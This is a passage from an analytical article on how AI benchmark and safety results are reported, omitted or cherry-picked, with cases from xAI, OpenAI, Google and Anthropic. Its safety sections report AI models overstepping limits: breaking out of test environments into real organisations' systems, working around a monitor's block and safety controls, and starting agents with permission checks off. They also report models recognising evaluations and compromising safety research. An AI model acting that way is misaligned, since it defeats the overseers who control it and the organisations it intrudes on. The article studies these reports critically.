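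The same problem affects another of their main findings, that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, or three of 28 fields. The tool takes much of this information from automatically generated descriptions, and it has matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The median is therefore low mainly because two-thirds of the benchmarks have no description in the tool, though some of them may be well documented elsewhere.

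Reading one model's documents closely avoids this problem but covers much less ground. When Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in a standard form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, they could not identify the scoring rule for six of its 11 benchmarks. One of the six was LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and coding scores can depend heavily on whether the model had one attempt or several. The omission hardly matters for a mathematics test, since most readers will correctly guess that the score is the percentage of right answers.

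### Results from developers and from outsiders

Independent tests are the most direct check on a developer's figures, but few results are checked this way. In the *Evaluation Cards* data, 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

When organisations did report the same model, benchmark and scoring rule, their scores often differed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such groups of scores, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. This percentage comes from a small part of the data, and the tool flagged only 7.2% of all the pairs with more than one reporting party.

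The threshold also doesn't account for the margin of error. On a test with 30 questions, two extra correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points, so a gap of that size can easily be chance. Three organisations published scores between 84.7% and 98.9% for GPT-5 on MATH-500. That test has 500 questions, so chance can't explain the difference. The organisations probably ran the test in different ways, and someone who saw only one of the scores wouldn't know about the others.

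Some of the disagreements may come from the tool. Its software matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and in a check it got 98.3% of model names right but only 77.4% of benchmark names. One organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the benchmark MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8%, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so they may have tested different models.

The amount of outside testing depends on the subject. Only the developer had reported results in 15.1% of cases for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The safety figure is surprisingly low, since developers publish many of their own safety tests. It may be low because results from system cards are less likely to reach the database than results from public leaderboards.

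Outsiders supply most of the public results for well-known models. The tool lists 213 results for GPT-5, of which OpenAI reported 27. If a developer publishes a one-sided table for a well-known model, outsiders will probably fill many of the gaps within weeks or months. They can do much less about private tests or models that few people evaluate.

### Facts that are disclosed but hard to find

Some developers publish more than most people could read, although surveys of missing information can give the impression that they publish too little. Campsie and colleagues, who write for the newsletter Free Systems, gathered about 476,000 words for their comparison of 22 model and system cards. At 250 words a minute, reading all of it would take about 32 hours, and reading a system card of average length would take two hours.

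Campsie and colleagues found the cards hard to compare for reasons other than length. Some concentrate on capabilities and others on safety, and the number of tests reported ranges from a handful to dozens. When two cards include the same benchmark, the developers may have used different tools, subsets of the tasks or amounts of reasoning. The comparison shows how much work a reader must do to find out what is missing, but it gives no rates of omission because Campsie and colleagues didn't check the cards against a list of items and count the missing ones.

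*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a better measure of this difficulty, although the survey had another purpose. It scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information. Six of the companies didn't submit a report, so the researchers searched public documents themselves and had an AI agent do the same search.

On average, the agent found information that the researchers had overlooked for 13 of the 100 items per company, even though the researchers study AI disclosure professionally and had a checklist. The agent missed information that the researchers had found for eight items. The agent did best with facts scattered across many documents and worst with those that required close reading of a few. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its findings.

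A buyer without a checklist will presumably miss much more. A margin of error on page 150 of Model A's system card is little help to most people who see the release announcement, though a careful reader or a journalist can find it and correct the others.

A reader can ask a chatbot how many times a developer ran a test and get an answer from a 200-page document in seconds. This doesn't help readers who don't think to ask about the number of runs.

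Shorter summaries are another solution. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that grew out of the same comparison, presents 28 models as trading cards. The card for GPT-6 Astra reduces about 28,000 words to a capability score of 99, a short description and some benchmark results. Such summaries are a convenient place to start, but their writers must also decide what to leave out.

### Why transparency scores fell

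The companies in the Transparency Index scored 41 out of 100 on average in 2025, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Of the 100 items in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several of the others stricter. The drop from 2024 therefore does not by itself show that AI companies became much more secretive.

The 2024 and 2025 editions also scored different sets of companies. Four of the 13 companies scored in 2025 were new to the index: DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. The nine companies that had also taken part in 2024 averaged about 49 in 2025, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall in the average score.

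Some evidence still suggests a real decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's results summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. For the 2024 index, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used in training, but it did not do so for the 2025 index. However, IBM and Writer improved their scores, and IBM's 95 is the highest in the index's history.

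The most relevant result is that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed contamination, meaning how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A developer may not know of every overlap, but it can search its own data for exact copies of test questions, which outsiders usually can't do.

A high score in the index doesn't mean a company's benchmark tables are sound. Many of the items, such as water use and organisational structure, are unrelated to testing, and none is about confidence intervals, sample sizes or numbers of runs. Wan and colleagues also found that companies publish many evaluations but often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat them.

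### Margins of error in research papers

The best available count of how often people report uncertainty comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of academic papers that introduced new benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, used keywords and an AI model to narrow these to 522, and then had 29 experts choose and read the final 445.

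Only 16% of the 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because reviewers did not always agree. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, they would give the same answer about 76% of the time.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that, despite this finding, some of the differences in the other papers may be more than noise. But readers have to work out for themselves which ones are large enough to take seriously, and they can do so only if the paper gives the number of questions.

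The finding also helps explain why developers omit margins of error. Most benchmark writers omit them too, even though they often have no model of their own to promote. This suggests that companies that omit them are often following the custom of their field, not trying to make a lead look more certain.

However, benchmark papers are a poor substitute for system cards, and the main findings of these surveys don't include how often 2026 system cards give confidence intervals, sample sizes or numbers of runs. The 28 models on the Free Systems site would be a reasonable sample for counting this. Researchers should ideally count individual results, because a card might give a margin of error for one test and omit it for 40 others. They should also record whether the margin appears next to the score or in an appendix.

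### Outdated models in academic papers

Omissions by academics can make AI look less capable than it is. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They measured how far the tested models were behind the best publicly available models at the time of the tests, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

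Among the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated, the median was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap in the papers grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap depends on when the researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave a date. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the others. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the 10.45-point figure. This may be because researchers who record the date are more likely to use recent models, or because the estimated dates are too late, which would make the models look more outdated than they were. Either way, the 10.45 figure is probably not safe to quote on its own.

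Testing an old model isn't misleading if readers know the model is old, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the papers' abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. They give the hypothetical example of a study in which GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, does badly at diagnosing patients without web search or other tools. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI does. Neither mentions which model was tested or under what conditions.

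Papers often omit details about elicitation as well. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts said whether this reasoning was turned on. A reader of the other papers can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or a setting that the researchers could have changed.

These omissions matter most when a paper reports failure, because newer models may be able to do the task by the time the paper is published. A paper that reports success remains a fair guide, since the best models of 2026 can very likely do a task that a model from 2024 could do. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models, so nobody knows how many of the negative conclusions would change.

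They don't accuse researchers of bad faith. Publication takes months, and the best models may be too expensive for a university team or not yet available to it. These are good reasons to test an older model, but they don't explain why the abstract leaves out its name, which the researchers know and could add in a few words.

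## Disputed capability claims

Unlike surveys, individual cases can sometimes show that a developer left out an unfavourable result, because a rival or an outside tester has the missing number. The cases below involve xAI, OpenAI and Google, and people noticed them because the models were famous and outsiders could check at least some of the scores. An omission about a little-known model on a private test would probably go unnoticed, so the cases don't show how common the practice is. They also don't show what the charts' creators intended.

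### Grok 3: 64 answers against one

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 in February 2025. The release announcement, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), gave the model's score on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 as 93.3%, "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The label in brackets means majority voting over 64 answers to each problem.

xAI's chart put two Grok 3 models ahead of o3-mini (high), the strongest OpenAI model then available. But OpenAI's model had a single-attempt score. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the single-attempt scores for xAI's models too, which makes a fair comparison possible:

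| Scoring on AIME 2025 | Grok 3 | Grok 3 mini | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of 64 answers | 93.3% | 90.8% | Missing from the chart |
| Single attempt | 77.3% | 82% | 86.6% |

xAI compared Grok 3's voting score with the single-attempt score of OpenAI's o3-mini (high), which put Grok 3 ahead by 6.7 points. When both models were scored on single attempts, Grok 3 was 9.3 points behind. The voting score for o3-mini (high) is missing and can't be calculated from the other five scores, but voting helps a model that is usually right. If o3-mini (high) had gained as much from voting as Grok 3 mini did, it would have scored 95.4%, higher than both Grok models.

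AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the binomial standard error of a single-attempt score near 80% is about seven points. The critics were right that the chart compared unlike scores, but neither the 6.7-point lead it showed nor the 9.3-point deficit to OpenAI's model in the corrected comparison establishes which model is better at this kind of mathematics.

Within days, an OpenAI employee pointed out on the social network X that the score was missing. ChainCatcher's *OpenAI employees publicly accused xAI's latest AI model Grok3* (2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin insisted the company had done nothing wrong and argued that OpenAI had published similar charts. Those charts compared OpenAI's own models with each other, so they are not quite the same, but they suggest that mixing the two kinds of score was an accepted habit in the field.

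xAI can also say that it disclosed the voting. A specialist would understand "cons@64", but a casual reader wouldn't, and even a specialist newsletter could miss it. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the models as using a "large but unspecified" amount of computation.

xAI handled the same problem better when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 academic questions, the company gave three scores and the conditions for each. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% in a version that uses several AI agents at once. Google's best model scored 26.9% with tools. The most impressive comparison, 44.4% against 26.9%, is a lead of 17.5 points, but a reader can see that the lead with tools alone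 is 11.7 points and that the extra agents account for the rest.

By August 2026, xAI was publishing a launch table for Grok 4.6 in which rivals had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks. *The table was honest*, a post on the personal blog Onyx Digital Intelligence, describes finding this table after expecting cherry-picking. According to a footnote, xAI used each rival's best self-reported or publicly available score. This slightly favours the rivals, since the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. xAI doesn't explain in the footnote how it chose the ten benchmarks, but a company that wanted to hide its losses would be unlikely to choose these.

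### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, about four months before releasing it. The announcement included a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for Epoch AI by more than 60 mathematicians. No other model had scored above 2%.

OpenAI's chart had a two-tone bar for o3. The dark part reached about 7% and the light part reached 25.2%, but OpenAI didn't label either part. Readers guessed that the dark part was a single-attempt score. In the launch video, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that the higher figure came from "aggressive" settings for test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. He didn't say how much computation o3 had used or whether it had used voting.

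When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%, some 15 points below the announced score. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which is four times the standard error of the difference (about 3.7 points, given that OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290). Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation, a better set-up around the model, or an easier set of problems. OpenAI's staff said that they had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, the organisation behind another benchmark, confirmed that the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December, and that every released version used less computation than the tested one.

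The released o3 still scored well above the 2% that earlier models had managed, so readers were right to conclude that OpenAI had made a large advance. The omission mattered more for readers who expected to buy a model that could solve a quarter of the problems, which the released version could not do.

OpenAI could easily have described the conditions more fully, as ARC Prize did for its own test results on the same day. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet reported that o3 scored 75.7% within a stated budget of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. He also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on the benchmark's public training questions. Readers could see that the extra computation raised the score by 11.8 points and judge whether the gain was worth the expense.

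OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this became public only on the day of the o3 announcement, several weeks after Epoch AI introduced the benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the questions and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50.

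OpenAI's access to the answers doesn't mean it trained o3 on them. One check would be to compare o3's score on the 50 hidden questions with its score on the other 250, but 50 questions are too few to reliably detect a modest gap. With a true score near 25%, the gap would have to be about 19 points for the comparison to detect it 80% of the time. The check would probably miss a ten-point increase from training on the questions.

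### Coding scores on 477 of 500 tasks

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real software problems. OpenAI left out 23 of them in 2025 because they wouldn't run on its systems. It disclosed the omission in notes to its announcements, and for GPT-4.1 it also calculated that the score would fall from 54.6% to 52.1% if all 23 counted as failures.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had just reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500, so GPT-5 appeared to be 0.4 points ahead. GPT-5's score on the full test would have been about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks, and about 76% if it had solved them all. Claude's score is inside that range, so including the missing tasks could have changed which model came first.

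The lead is well within sampling error, at about a fifth of each score's standard error of roughly two points. A reader who knew the margin of error would call the result a tie with or without knowing about the 23 missing tasks. Those tasks would matter more for judging whether GPT-5 had passed a fixed threshold, such as 73%.

### Google's Gemini 4 Argon table

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and opened it to the public on 13 October with a table comparing it on 19 tests with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026) counted 14 first places for Argon. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by AI software, counted 13 wins, one tie and five losses. The two counts match if the tie is treated as a first place.

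The Stochastic Parrot also noted that Google had left out Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was missing too. Google had a fair excuse in September, because both models came out only days before it first announced Argon (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). The excuse is weaker for a table published two weeks later, when independent evaluators had tested both models.

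Their results show how much the missing models would have changed the comparison. The Intelligence Index averages many tests, and Terminal-Bench 4 tests work in a computer's command line. The figures for both come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and from the evaluator's post in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Vals Index covers work in fields such as finance and law. Its figures come from Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, except the one for Opus 5.5, which Actu Alt Plus took from Google's table.

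| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (left out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, September | 53 | 53 | 58 | 56 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 57% | 59% | 60% | 64% |
| Vals Index | 68.9% | 63.1% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

Google left out Sonnet 5.5, which beat Argon by three points on the Intelligence Index and by seven on Terminal-Bench 4. But Google included Opus 5.5, which was five points ahead of Argon on the Intelligence Index. Omitting Sonnet hid a strong and cheaper alternative, but it didn't make Argon look like the best model overall to anyone who knew how Opus compared. Google also left out GPT-6.1 Sol, but this helped Google even less, because Sol scored 52 on the index, one point below Argon.

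*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) repeats Google's claim to first place on the Vals Index, which also holds. Argon leads by about 1.9 points whether the closest rival is Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet. The two Claude models may have nearly identical scores, or someone may have confused them.

The table also included results unfavorable to Argon. Of the four coding tests, Argon narrowly won DeepSWE and Vibe Code Bench but lost FrontierSWE by 10.5 points and Terminal-Bench 4 by nine. It averaged 70.6% on coding, behind Opus 5.5 at 73.3% and Astra at 71.9%. If Google had printed only the two tests Argon won, readers would have thought Argon was the best of the four models at coding.

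The Stochastic Parrot found that Google had produced Argon's score itself on ten of the 19 tests, which gives a developer some room to choose favourable settings. There is no sign that Google did so on Terminal-Bench 4. Google's figure for Argon, 57.4%, matches the 57% that Artificial Analysis measured. Its figure for Opus 5.5, 66.4%, is more than six points higher than Artificial Analysis found, so Google's table showed Argon losing by a wider margin than the independent test did.

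Four weeks after Argon first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index that added two tests, revised three and removed three. Argon and Astra had tied at 53 in the old version, but in the new one Astra scored 57 and Argon 50. Part of the change comes from Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test that makes up 15% of the index. Astra beat Argon on it by 10.5 points in Google's table, and if Artificial Analysis found a similar difference, that test alone would account for about 1.6 points of the seven-point gap.

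Artificial Analysis doesn't make either model, and it presumably changed the tests to keep the index difficult and relevant. A reasonable choice of tests can therefore change a comparison by seven points without anyone favouring a side. So a worse outside average is, on its own, weak evidence that a developer reported results selectively.

The choice of comparator can have an even larger effect if a developer compares a model only with its predecessor. In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Raschka looked at Google's model card for Gemma 4 31B. The model scored 80.0% on the coding test LiveCodeBench, up from 29.1% for Gemma 3. But the Chinese company Alibaba reported 80.7% for its similarly sized Qwen3.5-27B, which was also about a point ahead on two tests of general and scientific knowledge. Raschka treats the comparison with Qwen as rough, because each company ran its own tests.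 The comparison with Gemma 3 is the one people need when upgrading from it, but people choosing a new model need the comparison with Qwen.

### Which cases count as cherry-picking

The cases meet the three conditions for cherry-picking to different degrees:

| What readers lacked | Did the developer have it? | Would it change the conclusion? | Did leaving it out favour the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
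| A like-for-like score for Grok 3's rival | Yes for single attempts, perhaps not for voting | Yes, the lead becomes a deficit | Yes |
| The settings behind o3's 25.2% | Yes | Yes for buyers, no for o3's lead over earlier models | Yes |
| OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath | Yes | It would lower confidence in the score | Yes |
| GPT-5's results on 23 coding tasks | No, and OpenAI disclosed the gap | Only near a fixed threshold | Unclear |
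| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Google's table | Yes for some tests, from outside evaluators | Slightly | On some tests |

Grok 3 is hard to classify as a case of selective omission. If xAI never gave o3-mini (high) 64 attempts per question, it had no such result to omit. But it did have single-attempt scores for its own models, which it could have compared directly with OpenAI's. Instead, it used its higher 64-attempt scores to claim the lead. Readers could have corrected this flawed comparison if they knew what "cons@64" meant and which score it applied to.

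The o3 result fits the account better. OpenAI knew which settings it had used and could have explained the two parts of the bar in one sentence under the chart. Labelling them seems unlikely to have revealed a competitive secret. Even so, Chen's comment in the video makes it less likely that the company was trying to conceal the extra computation altogether. Meta's use of a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena is similar, since the advertised score also belonged to a model that customers couldn't get.

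Google's table is a weak example of selective omission, because developers often compare their flagship models with other flagships, and Sonnet 5.5 is not Anthropic's flagship. If Google adds Sonnet to later tables in which its own model wins, that would suggest the omission was selective.

Some famous mistakes in AI charts are drawing errors rather than omissions. When OpenAI presented GPT-5's coding scores in August 2025, it drew a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%, and bars of equal height for 69.1% and 30.8%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this a "mega chart screwup". The printed numbers were right, so viewers could spot the error by reading them, and it spread as a joke within hours. The 23 missing tasks concerned the same benchmark and launch, but viewers couldn't have discovered them from the chart.

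False statements, such as the scores Anthropic published under the wrong model's name, are another category. xAI's 93.3% isn't a false statement, because Grok 3 achieved that score under the stated conditions.

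## Omissions in safety reports

The disputes over Grok 3 and o3 were about what a model can do. Safety claims are more often about what a model didn't do, such as help testers plan an attack, lie about its work or obey instructions hidden in a web page. Solving a problem once is enough to show that a model can solve it, but a model may still give a harmful answer after any number of harmless ones. Readers therefore need to know how many trials the testers ran and how hard they tried to make the model fail.

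Developers also have less incentive to be thorough in safety tests than in benchmarks, because drawing out a model's best performance raises its benchmark score, while testing less can produce a reassuring safety result. Suppose Model A's developer reports that it found no case of the model helping with a cyberattack. That could be true whether skilled hackers made 20,000 attempts or one employee tried five prompts.

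### What zero failures can show

Suppose testers try 200 times to make Model A leak a customer's private data and never succeed. If the model leaks the data with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing no leaks in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 200 tries it gives an upper limit of 1.5%, so a model that faces this situation 10 million times could plausibly leak the data anywhere from zero to 150,000 times.

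| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 15,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1,500 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The bound is too low if the trials are not independent. If the 200 trials were 20 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and the model always did the same thing within a scenario, the test effectively covered only 20 cases and the bound rises to 14%. The bound is also too low if the grader misses failures. If the grader detects only half of the leaks, the bound doubles to 3%.

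More trials don't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated, which it didn't always put into words.

The total number of trials can also be misleading. Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit that puts a model through simulated scenarios, roughly 2,000 of them according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). If a type of misbehaviour never appeared in 2,000 independent scenarios, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.15%. But if only 100 of those scenarios gave the model a chance to delete a user's files, the upper bound for deleting files would be 3%.

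OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains several zeros of this kind. In one test, a second AI model had just blocked one of the tested model's actions. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and exploited gaps in the blocking system in 0.3%. Astra did neither. The text doesn't give the number of runs, but a rate that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286. If Astra had that many runs, its true rate could be about 1%, still far below Sol's 5%. The improvement is convincing, but the zero doesn't prove that Astra always obeys a block.

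A reported rate of 0.0% doesn't rule out rare failures. In simulated workplaces, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases, but the rate was 0.3% when OpenAI added a policy telling the model to ask for approval before risky actions. Disruptions were probably rare with or without the policy and happened not to occur in one set of runs, rather than the policy making Astra more disruptive. Six days after publication, OpenAI updated the card to warn that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

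The number of attempts matters as much for attacks as it does for pass@k scores, but each extra attempt helps the attacker. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. At that rate, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also reports the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, which was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol on a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan.

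### How hard the testers looked

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed transcripts of its own past tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three cases Anthropic found in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

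The transcripts contained the evidence before anyone looked. A week earlier, Anthropic could perhaps have said truthfully that it knew of no such incident, and by the conditions set out above, that would not have been cherry-picking. But a developer can always say how it searched, and readers here lacked that information. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incident disclosures.

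Rates from monitoring also need context. In the same September card, which covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety controls during internal use, and very rarely started other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The executive summary doesn't give the number of outputs monitored, so there could have been a handful of cases or, if Anthropic monitored 100 million outputs, almost 10,000.

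Outside testing is reassuring only to the extent that the testers had time and access. For the Claude Opus 5.5 card, published later in September, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, examined whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research. It had ten business days of access and used five tasks for its capability tests. METR states that it did not aim to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

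Anthropic says in the card's executive summary that external testing produced findings consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. This is accurate, but a reader who sees only that sentence may think METR's check was broader than it was.

### "Quietly beneath a reassuring headline"

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the clearest sign of overly favourable presentation was that Anthropic disclosed safety regressions (results worse than an earlier model's) "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

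Simula mentions three regressions in Mythos 5. The model had become worse at handling the risk of self-harm and at resisting prompt injection. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it was also about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research.

The self-harm regression is easy to find because Anthropic acknowledges it in the card's two-page executive summary, although the paragraph that mentions it begins by saying that the models perform similarly to earlier ones. Anthropic adds that new instructions on claude.ai, its chat service, largely fixed the problem. Those instructions may not help people who use the model through another company's product, which can have different ones.

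Simula and Anthropic may both be right about prompt injection, because the answer depends on which model Mythos 5 is compared with. On Anthropic's coding and computer-use safety tests, it scored between two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's description of this performance as "broadly" comparable seems fair.

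Simula's description fits the safety research result best. The executive summary doesn't mention the result, and the section on the institute's alignment tests starts on page 129. In the release announcement, Anthropic wrote that misaligned behaviour in its own automated assessment was low and similar to Opus 4.8's. This can also be true, because an average can hide a large change in one behaviour. If failures rose from 1% to 7% on one of 50 equally weighted tests, the average failure rate would rise by only 0.12 percentage points.

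But Simula's summary also omits context, giving the sevenfold increase without the underlying rates or the number of trials. If the older model failed once in 200 trials and Mythos 5 failed seven times, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. If the failures rose from 10 to 70, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the result would be important enough to put on the card's first page.

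Simula also criticised a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without users' knowledge. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic changed a safeguard of this kind that covers frontier AI development. An older Opus model now answers such requests, and Anthropic's own apps notify the user.

Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce some of the best benchmark results in the card because they depend on Anthropic's internal software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The results may still be correct, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's account of them. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either company about contamination and comparisons with other models, even though Anthropic had stopped disclosing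 some details about contaminated training data.

The September card for Opus 5.5 is more direct. Anthropic says in the executive summary that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models evaluated when tested as an agent without its production safeguards. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances, even though it did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test.

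Anthropic's release announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mentions neither problem in the safety paragraph near the top. The paragraph highlights the model's record scores on the behavioural audit and its greater resistance to prompt injection than Opus 5, and adds that the testing "still has limits". People who read only this short version miss the qualifications, as happened with the vaccine headlines on Facebook.

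### "All cyber evaluations we report"

Anthropic also says in the Opus 5.5 card that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on "all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". The claim covers only the tests Anthropic chose to publish, and Anthropic doesn't say in the executive summary whether there were others.

The cyber capability tests that Anthropic reports on vary from card to card. The June card for Mythos 5 has sections on four of the company's own tests. The July card for Opus 5 reports five, two of them new, and the September card for Mythos 5.1 again has sections on four.

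| Test | Mythos 5 (June) | Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OSS-Fuzz | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firefox 147 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CyberGym | Yes | No | No |
| CyScenarioBench | No | Yes | No |
| ExploitGym | No | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic introduced CyScenarioBench in July but had no section on it two months later. Readers know that Anthropic can run this test, so by Dye's reasoning they have some grounds for suspicion. But Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for leaving it out, such as the test being too easy for the new model, too expensive, or flawed. It also isn't obvious whether a developer would rather hide a high score, which makes a model look more dangerous, or a low one, which makes it look less capable.

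A developer can explain in one sentence why a safety report omits a test. OpenAI does this in the Astra card for two older prompt injection tests, which it says it retired because recent models had saturated them.

Google DeepMind makes a broader promise on its frontier safety page, where it tells readers that they can see "the full results from our evaluations" in its safety reports. Given that promise, a report that omitted a relevant result would be a half-truth. In its report for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain", because there is little historical or experimental data. This warning is useful, but a range would be more informative.

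### Margins of error for bad news

Developers sometimes mention statistical uncertainty in safety reports. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says the model scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election integrity, "but within the margin of error". In the same sentence, Anthropic says Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed on political prompts, but doesn't say whether that difference was also within the margin.

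Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1's accuracy on factual questions was slightly below Mythos 5's "(within error bars)" but ahead of all other Claude models, without saying whether that lead is also within error bars. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that performance on image tests generally improved and that the one regression it names, on hateful content, is not statistically significant. It doesn't say whether the improvements are statistically significant.

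In each case the developer mentions uncertainty when reporting an unfavourable difference but not when reporting the favourable one next to it. Three sentences are too few to show a habit, and the full results may include margins for both. OpenAI also gives 95% confidence intervals for every model in its table of fixed jailbreak tests, which measure whether a model resists prompts written to get around its safety training.

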